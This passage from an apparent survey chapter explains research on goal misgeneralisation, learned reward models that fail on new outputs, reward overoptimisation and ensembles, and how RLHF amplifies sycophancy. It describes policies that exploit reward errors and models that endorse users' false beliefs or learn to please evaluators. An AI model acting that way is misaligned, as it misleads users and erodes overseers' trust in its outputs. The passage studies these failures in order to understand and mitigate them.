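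When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. If they had all learned "yellow" or all learned "line", they should have made the same choice. The split seems to come from how computers store colour. The agent receives separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can find a yellow line using only the red numbers, or only the green ones, and get the same reward. An agent that used green would pick a green line in the test, which could look like a preference for shape.

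To check this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both colours. Agents that chose the green line over the red one also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unaccounted for.

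One result contradicts or at least complicates this. When the agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, only the red values in the image carried information about the goal, so the researchers expected no goal misgeneralisation. But given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents went for each. The researchers say they can't explain this.

Most of these agents could find either object quickly, so their training scores would not have revealed the differences. Langosco and colleagues had also found consistent behaviour across several seeds with the objects they tested, but that didn't show which feature the agents used.

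Some behaviours were so rare that a few repeated runs would almost certainly miss them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one capable agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. If one run in 512 produces a behaviour, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including it. The researchers suspect that large models have such outliers too, but training a frontier model hundreds of times to find out isn't feasible.

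In a later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape affected the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of what the original maze experiment suggested. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of image-processing network they used, but Langosco and colleagues used the same broad type. So there doesn't seem to be a simple rule about whether such agents prefer colour or shape.

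The order of training also mattered. After training on a second goal, agents kept some preference for features of the first, even when those features no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about what was new in the second. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would value the ring shape less than if the first goal had shared no features with the second.

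Brown and Young could predict much of this for a larger set of 298 agents, using a model with 57 parameters. When they fitted the model only to agents trained on one goal, it still predicted the choices of agents trained on two. However, they trained each agent with a single seed, so their results show regularities across many agents but not how differently one agent would have turned out on a second run.

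### Levels that distinguish the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a small share of varied levels may not be enough, although the CoinRun result might suggest that 2% is. They divide levels by whether the proxy goal leads to bad behaviour in them.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as in a CoinRun level with the coin at the far end. Training on such levels can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

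Let p be the share of distinguishing levels in training and q the larger share after deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Suppose also that returns lie between 0 and 1. Real training doesn't find the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it may stop at any policy within some tolerance ε of the best average return. Theorem 1 then states that if p ≤ ε, there is a policy π with

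V(π, training) ≥ V\*(training) − ε, but V(π, deployment) < V\*(deployment) − qC

where V is the average return on the true goal and V\* is the best achievable. This policy also pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment.

The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy in every level. The policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, and its average loss in training is at most p. After deployment, it loses more than C on a share q of the levels. With p and ε both at 1%, C at 0.8 and q at 90%, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.72 on average after deployment.

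Testing on more levels from the training mix may not reveal that the agent learned the wrong goal. If the two goals conflict in 1% of levels, a test on 100 random levels includes none of those levels with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A test needs 299 levels for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if a test does include one, failing one level out of 100 lowers the average return by at most 0.01, which is easy to mistake for noise. A developer would have to look at individual failures or build levels in which the two goals conflict.

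Theorem 1 shows only that training *can* end with such a policy. It doesn't give the probability or account for the tendency of particular networks to learn some solutions rather than others, which strongly affected the colour experiments.

### Training where the policy has most to gain

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose giving more weight to levels with high *regret*. A policy's regret in a level ℓ is the gap between the best possible expected return there and its own:

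G(π, ℓ) = max V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ), with the maximum over all policies π′

*Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy with the lowest expected regret on its worst mix of levels. It is as if an adversary picked the levels where the policy falls furthest short. If the policy runs past coins, the adversary picks levels with coins in the middle until the policy collects them.

According to Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mix. A proxy-following policy that loses 0.72 after deployment therefore can't be within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case regret. The guarantee is weaker when the agent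 sees only part of the level, because a loss may be unavoidable in some levels, and a smaller, avoidable loss in others would not raise the worst-case regret.

Looking only for levels with low returns doesn't work, because every policy may get a low return on them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a cheese maze, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Using regret avoids this problem because the best possible return on an impossible level is zero, so the regret is also zero.

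The experiments compared ordinary training on random levels with regret-based training in three small grid games. The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training stopped producing goal misgeneralisation.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
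| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes and scored highly on the proxy goal in the test mazes, so they didn't lack skill. Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

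The thresholds also depend on how the agent's input encodes the objects. The researchers encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they encoded each position once, ordinary training worked fairly well even with few distinguishing levels. The 1% threshold therefore partly reflects the bias the researchers built into the input.

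The regret-based methods keep a collection of 4,096 levels. They repeatedly draw new levels, estimate the policy's regret on each, and keep those with the highest regret for training. One method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels it has already used. Levels where the policy fails therefore become more common in its training data. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked with a share of 1%, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

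### Where regret-based training still failed

An adversary can only select levels that it can find, so most of the regret-based methods also failed eventually as distinguishing levels became rarer. When the original mix contained none, the main versions had none to select, because ACCEL's changes could move walls but not separate the cheese from the corner. When the researchers allowed changes that separated the two, ACCEL learned the true goal even without distinguishing levels in the original mix.

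Regret is also hard to measure because it depends on the best possible return in a level. The practical method substituted the best return the agent had achieved there. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so their best return was far below what was possible and the estimated regret was too low. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training on random levels. Exact values are unavailable for most real tasks, but the researchers could compute them for these small mazes. With exact values, ACCEL worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

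Maps of the agents' performance for each cheese position also showed that some policies failed at certain positions despite doing well elsewhere. A good average on distinguishing levels can therefore hide these failures. Regret-based runs took about twice as long as ordinary ones because the methods require playing extra levels to decide which to keep.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they have found them, and that the reward is correct there. A simulator can often produce unusual levels, and in a maze it is easy to check whether the mouse reached the cheese. In RLHF, the reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual cases, so searching for cases with high regret could train the policy on errors in the reward.

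*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses how a system trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of learning to be honest, even if every evaluation in training was correct. The two goals conflict only where the evaluator would approve a false answer or reject a true one. If developers found such a case and trained on it using the evaluator's feedback as the reward, they would be rewarding the system for predicting approval. Minimax regret wouldn't help, because it measures regret with that same reward. The developers would need some other way to check the answer.

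## Reward models that agree in testing and disagree on new outputs

In the coin and cheese games, the reward was correct but the policies learned the wrong goal from it. In RLHF, the reward itself comes from a trained network, which can rank its training comparisons correctly and still misjudge other outputs. The policy trained on its scores may behave well anyway, so that policy's behavior is a weak test of the reward model. A stronger test is to train a new policy with the same reward model.

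### Training a new agent on an old reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran this test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The agent never received the true reward, which is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Instead, the researchers cut its movements into 50-step clips, and a program compared random pairs of clips by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their true rewards, so its choices were noisy but not systematically biased. After each batch of comparisons, the researchers updated the reward network, trained the agent on its scores and collected new clips. They ran 50 rounds, with 2,000 comparisons in all.

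They then froze the reward network and used it to train a new agent from random weights with the same algorithm. They used the true reward only to measure the new agent's performance.

The experiment varied how long the first agent trained between batches of comparisons. Its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each setting, the researchers ran the reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward. A single new agent might fail through bad luck in its own training, so 50 agents per setting give much better evidence about the rewards.

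The longer a first agent trained, the better it ran, but the less true reward its successors earned. Anyone who chose among these reward models by the first agents' performance would have picked the ones that produced the worst successors.

The clips may explain this. In a run with 8 million steps, most clips showed behaviour with a high true reward, so the comparisons were largely between good clips. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the range from poor to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward network in the long runs overfitted to good running and learned little about the transition from bad to good, which an agent starting from random weights has to go through. The first agent probably avoided the problem because it learned from a succession of reward networks, and the early ones had trained on its own early clips.

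Here the agent's success removed from the data the cases that the reward network needed, much as the agent's routine in the Frozen T-Maze removed the cases that would have kept it flexible.

The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis. The effect didn't appear in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to walk to a corner. There, the new agents did slightly better than the first ones, and training the first agent for longer didn't hurt the new ones. The researchers think that in such a small world the first agent either finds the best policy or fails completely, so gradual damage is unlikely.

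When a reward network produces one working agent but fails to train the next, the method has learned a policy and not a reward. Nobody can safely reuse that network with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent. McKinney and colleagues accept that the failure doesn't matter to people who need only a passable policy in the exact training environment.

The objection is weaker for language models, because RLHF usually trains the policy on a frozen reward model. The policy starts in a better position than the new HalfCheetah agents, since its first outputs resemble the ones people compared. The problem arises later, when training moves its outputs away from those.

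### High scores in places the first agent avoided

McKinney and colleagues also built an environment small enough to inspect the learned reward at every position. It is a 20 × 20 grid with an inside room and an outside room, separated by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The first agents mostly did so, so few clips came from the outside room. The comparisons therefore barely constrained the reward network there, and it gave some outside cells high scores by accident. When one of these scores is higher than any score inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to go outside and stay on that cell.

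Some new agents trained on a single reward network did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The researchers then replaced the single network with an *ensemble*, the average of five networks each trained on a different random resample of the comparisons. With the ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as its predecessor. The first agents performed about the same with one network or five, so comparing them would not have revealed this difference.

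The average is safer because separate networks seldom make the same accidental error. Suppose the errors in 200 outside cells were independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest error would be about 2.7 points on average, and training an agent to maximize reward would steer it towards that cell. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √5, which cuts the largest error to about 1.2 points. These numbers are only a rough guide, because errors in neighbouring cells of a real network are related.

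### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for the same weakness in language models, using comparisons made by people. They first trained five versions of Google's language model T5 from scratch on ordinary web text, a stage called *pretraining*. The versions differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each version into a reward model five times, with different seeds but the same human feedback. This produced 25 reward models per task, and they repeated the process at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

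In one task the policy summarises Reddit posts, and in another it continues a conversation as a helpful assistant. The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on human comparisons held back from training. At the largest size, they predicted people's choices correctly 71.4% of the time for summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across the models, and 69.2% of the time for conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

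The researchers then used the reward models for *best-of-n* sampling, in which a policy generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This improves the output without training the policy. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models selected the same summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | By chance |
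|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

The scores suggest that this disagreement is only partly a harmless choice among summaries that are about equally good. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The average gain was 1.96 points when the same picks were scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 points when they were scored by models with different pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared under models with different pretraining seeds, even though they had been trained on the same human comparisons.

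Eisenstein and colleagues call this *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it produces models that do equally well on new data like the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. The goal in CoinRun was underspecified because the training levels fitted both "go right" and "get the coin". Oddly, the reward models' scores on unusual outputs depended heavily on chance differences in pretraining, a stage that involved no human feedback.

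This affects an older check, which Eisenstein and colleagues also discuss. Researchers split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to supply the reward for RLHF and the other only to evaluate the policy. Both scores rose at first, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved further from its starting point, much as training and test scores separate when a classifier overfits.

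The check could miss errors that both reward models share, and they may well share some because their base models were trained on the same pretraining data. In the summary scores, reward models with the same pretraining seed revealed a shortfall of 0.25 points, while the others revealed 0.53, which gives some idea of how much shared errors could hide.

### When more optimisation makes the output worse

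Some of the missing gain needs no special explanation. If a reward model's scores contain random noise, the highest of 64 scores will tend to belong to a response whose score the noise pushed up. Suppose that the score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normally distributed. Then the expected gain in true reward is a fixed share of the gain in score:

share = Var(X) / ( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

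For example, if the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the true reward, the share is 75%. The best-of-n results are similar. On reward models with different pretraining seeds, the gain was about 76% as large, whether the choice was among 2, 16 or 64 summaries.

Noise of this kind makes optimisation disappointing but never harmful, because a higher score still means a higher true reward on average. In practice, though, the true reward often rises and then falls while the learned score keeps rising, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements.

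Asking people for new judgements throughout training would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold score changed.

It rose and then fell, in a regular way. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The average gold score, measured from the starting model, followed

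best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues first fitted this formula to experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

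Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. This surprised the researchers, who thought a larger policy might exploit the reward model faster.

At any given divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score as policies trained without one. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

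They point out that well-behaved noise alone can't explain a falling gold score. Another cause may be the one seen in the two-room grid, where the reward network's errors were largest where it had no data, and an agent that maximised the score was drawn to those errors.

### Averaging several reward models

If the errors come from chance in training, an ensemble should help with language models too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued this from experiments that used a gold model in place of people. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, reached a more mixed conclusion.

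How much an average helps depends on how independent its members are. If each of k reward models has errors with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the errors of their average have variance

s² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.45 s, where s is the standard deviation for a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.77 s, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71 s. Reward models that share a pretraining seed agree more often on unusual outputs, so an ensemble of them will probably help less.

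In best-of-64 sampling for summaries, a larger reward model compared each pick with an output of the starting model. It scored the pick higher in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model had made the pick, 87.3% when an ensemble with one pretraining seed had, and 90.0% when an ensemble with five pretraining seeds had.

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, which changes the policy much more. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for conversation policies trained with the smallest reward models. Lower rows have a weaker KL penalty and therefore stronger optimisation.

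| Weight of the KL penalty (1/β) | Single reward model | Ensemble, one pretraining seed | Ensemble, five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward hardly mattered. With a weak one, the policy trained on a single reward model collapsed, while the policy trained on the more varied ensemble lost only part of its gain. Larger reward models also helped, and with 3-billion-parameter reward models, all three methods scored between 2.3 and 2.6 at the weakest penalty in the table.

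The larger reward model that supplied these scores was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it was judging, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on these comparisons, to judge which of two outputs was better. PaLM 2 also favoured the policies trained with ensembles, but its judgements revealed more cases in which extra optimisation had made the outputs worse, so the scores in the table may overstate the policies' quality.

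### Errors that every reward model shares

Averaging the reward models did not prevent the policies from picking up several habits. In the conversation data, lists made up about 8% of both the answers people preferred and the answers they rejected, so people showed no visible preference for lists. After RLHF with the ensemble, roughly half of all answers were lists. The same happened with three of the ensemble's five reward models when each served as the reward on its own.

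The summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. The passages copied word for word from the original post also became about twice as long. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that contains few claims has few opportunities for error, and every reward model in the ensemble scored such summaries highly.

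Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how far the policy moves from the training data. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about cases close to the line between good and bad, which is a useful warning. Far from the training data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then wrongly suggests that the reward is reliable. RLHF can move a policy a long way in that direction because the reward keeps rising.

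The same limitation applies to methods that use disagreement directly. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The scores they gave to one plain answer about who created Superman varied widely. The researchers then changed the KL penalty so that it depends on this variation. In place of the usual objective, the policy maximises

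r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

on average, where r is the mean of the ten scores and σ² is their variance. Moving towards a response therefore costs more if the reward models disagree about it.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of the small language model GPT-2 with this objective and 80 with the ordinary penalty, then scored them all with a larger, separate reward model. The average score was about the same for both groups, but 29% of the ordinary runs ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the runs with the new penalty. A developer who trained only once with the ordinary penalty would therefore have had nearly a one in three chance of making the model worse, and a good result would have been partly luck.

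In experiments with two newer models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the benefit ranged from large (36% down to 7%) to slight (48% down to 41%). For these experiments, the researchers simulated the uncertainty by asking a language model for the range of scores that a diverse population might give. They drew the reward at random from that range and treated its midpoint as the truth, which made the noise unbiased by design. Multiplying the penalty by σ² also makes it stronger wherever σ² is above 1, which alone could account for some of the improvement.

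An error shared by all ten reward models would go undetected. If they all overrate lists to the same degree, σ² is small, so the objective penalizes the policy less for writing lists than for changes the models disagree about.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers need new information about the affected outputs to correct an error that all the reward models share. They can get it by repeating the RLHF cycle with fresh comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this works over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

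Repeating the process reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, because the reward models had by then learned from similar outputs. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in every variation the researchers tried.

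The details of the cycle made a large difference. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Wolf and colleagues also tried a mixture of old and new comparisons that was no larger than a single round's data. This did only slightly better than using the newest comparisons alone, so the advantage of keeping all the comparisons seems to come more from the amount of data than from its variety.

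Each round's starting policy also mattered, and going back to the SFT model every time was safest. When training continued from the previous policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its outputs had become much less varied, which limited what later training could do. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds still didn't recover. A better reward model in a later round apparently can't always undo what a policy learned from a bad one.

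Restarting each round discards the progress made in the previous one. Wolf and colleagues found that the blended start benefited considerably from a larger reward model, and they suspect it might catch up with more rounds.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine that the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of the responses would make sense as answers to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can then raise the average true reward by more than

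σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The part with M comes from the number of responses the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so at most one can find the best of these. The highest of N normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The part with K arises because a policy that stays close to its starting model can't concentrate on the best responses, however accurately they have been identified.

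Because of the logarithm, more data raises the limit on improvement only slowly. If p is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ, and any divergence beyond about 5.3 is wasted. A million comparisons raise the limit to 4.5σ and the useful divergence to about 9.9. So a hundred times as much data allows a gain only about 37% larger.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The predicted pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It also held with noisy labels and with more than one optimisation method.

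The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. The limit stays flat when K grows beyond what the data support, and nothing in the formula makes the true reward fall. The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones. They would be useless otherwise, but this is also how they come to overrate every list.

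Like Wolf and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model to label comparisons, and it applied the same standard to every one. With human labellers, new comparisons can correct an error only if the labellers notice it and don't share it.

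## How optimisation enlarges a small preference for agreement

The overoptimised policies in the last section failed because their reward models scored unfamiliar text inaccurately. RLHF can also fail when the reward model predicts people's choices perfectly, if people slightly prefer something undesirable. The best-studied example is *sycophancy*, which Shapira and colleagues define as endorsing a user's false belief.

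In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. A sycophantic answer confirms this, while a corrective answer explains that muscle can't become fat. The belief can also be implicit, as when someone asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. A policy's sycophancy is its average probability of endorsing the user's false belief across a set of prompts that contain one.

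### Predicting the change from the starting model

The optimal policy under a KL penalty, π\*, multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(βr) and divides by Z(x). To see why this is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · [ log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + log Z(x) ]

Substituting this into the training objective gives

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) = (1/β) · [ log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π\*) ]

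Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy π, and a KL divergence is never negative. The right-hand side is therefore largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

Now let g(x, y) measure any behaviour of interest. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the new policy is the starting model's average of g · e^(βr), divided by Z(x), and Z(x) is itself the starting model's average of e^(βr). Subtracting the old average of g gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

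E_π\*[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov( g, e^(βr) ) / Z(x)

The covariance is over the starting model's responses. If responses with the behaviour tend to have higher values of e^(βr), the covariance is positive and training makes the behaviour more common. The right-hand side depends only on the starting model and the reward, so a developer could in principle predict the change before training by sampling responses and scoring them.

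For a behaviour that a response either has or lacks, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among those responses and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

change in the share = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers to a prompt agree with the user's mistake and score 1, while the other 70% correct it and score 0.5. At β = 2, m₁ is e² ≈ 7.39, m₀ is e ≈ 2.72, and Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 ≈ 4.12. The share of agreeing answers rises by 0.21 × 4.67 / 4.12 ≈ 0.24, from 30% to about 54%. At β = 4 it reaches about 76%.

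Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 points means people prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. So although the reward model has made no error, the policy at β = 4 agrees more often than people want it to, even by their own mistaken standard.

Training barely affects a model that almost never agrees wrongly, because the factor p(1 − p) is then close to zero. The table uses the same scores with different starting models.

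| Agreeing answers at the start | At β = 2 | At β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 97% |

If a model answers correctly whatever the user believes, optimisation has very little agreement to amplify. But at β = 20, even the model that started at 0.1% would agree about 96% of the time. Repeating the training has a similar effect to raising β. Two rounds at β = 2, the second starting from the result of the first, give the same 76% as one round at β = 4, because the KL penalty in the second round holds the policy close to a model that already agrees more often. Developers can also pass a habit on by reusing a model's outputs as training data, as happened with the word "goblin" at OpenAI.

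### Average scores and rare high scores

When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in any behaviour is approximately β · Cov(g, r). Sycophancy therefore increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Theorem 2 extends this to a set of prompts, showing that if the average covariance is positive, the behaviour becomes more common for every β up to some positive limit.

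The averages are not enough when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives the highest scores far more weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction of the change reverses as β grows. In a version with invented numbers, correcting answers always score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% are so well written that they score 5. Agreeing answers have a much lower average score, and at β = 0.5 their share of all answers falls from 30% to 22%. At β = 2 it rises to 93%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are the well-written kind. A developer who checked only a lightly trained policy would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy.

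Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule (Theorem 3). If U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response, the change in the behaviour is

n · Cov( g, Uⁿ⁻¹ )

U depends only on the ranking of the responses, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. In the original example, every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, so the reward model selects an agreeing answer whenever the n responses include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 76% for four responses and 99.7% for 16. It would be the same if the gap were 0.01 points instead of 0.5.

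### How labellers' preferences enter the reward

If labellers compare two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, their choice doesn't directly tell the reward model whether agreement is better than correction. That information comes from mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of a person preferring the first response. For a reward model that fits people's preferences exactly, Shapira and colleagues therefore show (in the proof of Theorem 4) that

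average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting = average of log( P / (1 − P) ) over mixed pairs

where P is the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer. Labellers who are indifferent in every mixed pair produce no gap, and a consistent 62% preference for agreement produces a gap of 0.5.

The gap can be negative even when labellers usually prefer agreement, because the formula averages log-odds, not probabilities. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

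Real preferences seldom fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Theorem 5 allows for this by subtracting a margin of error. The gap in average reward is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, the margin is 0.22, so average log-odds of 0.5 would still guarantee a positive gap.

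Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, since that person is likely to hold the belief expressed in it.

Studies of how people compare responses have found only a modest preference for agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed the probability that people preferred a response by more than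 about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but people also tended to favour truthful responses.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries.

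Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these numbers weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter them. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was right, for example when the user had made a correct factual claim. But when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, more agreeable responses had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. This difference is what one would expect if people favour agreement with their own prompts, although the datasets also differ in their topics, annotators and instructions.

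A modest preference can have a large effect after optimisation. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in Anthropic's data. If the same preference held for every false belief, and 30% of answers agreed with the belief at the start, optimisation with β = 4 would raise that share to about 64%. This is only a rough illustration, since many of the comparisons involved claims that deserved agreement.

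### Testing the prediction on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief, using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set by Sharma and colleagues. Some prompts included a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." Others followed an answer the model had already given with the challenge "Are you sure?"

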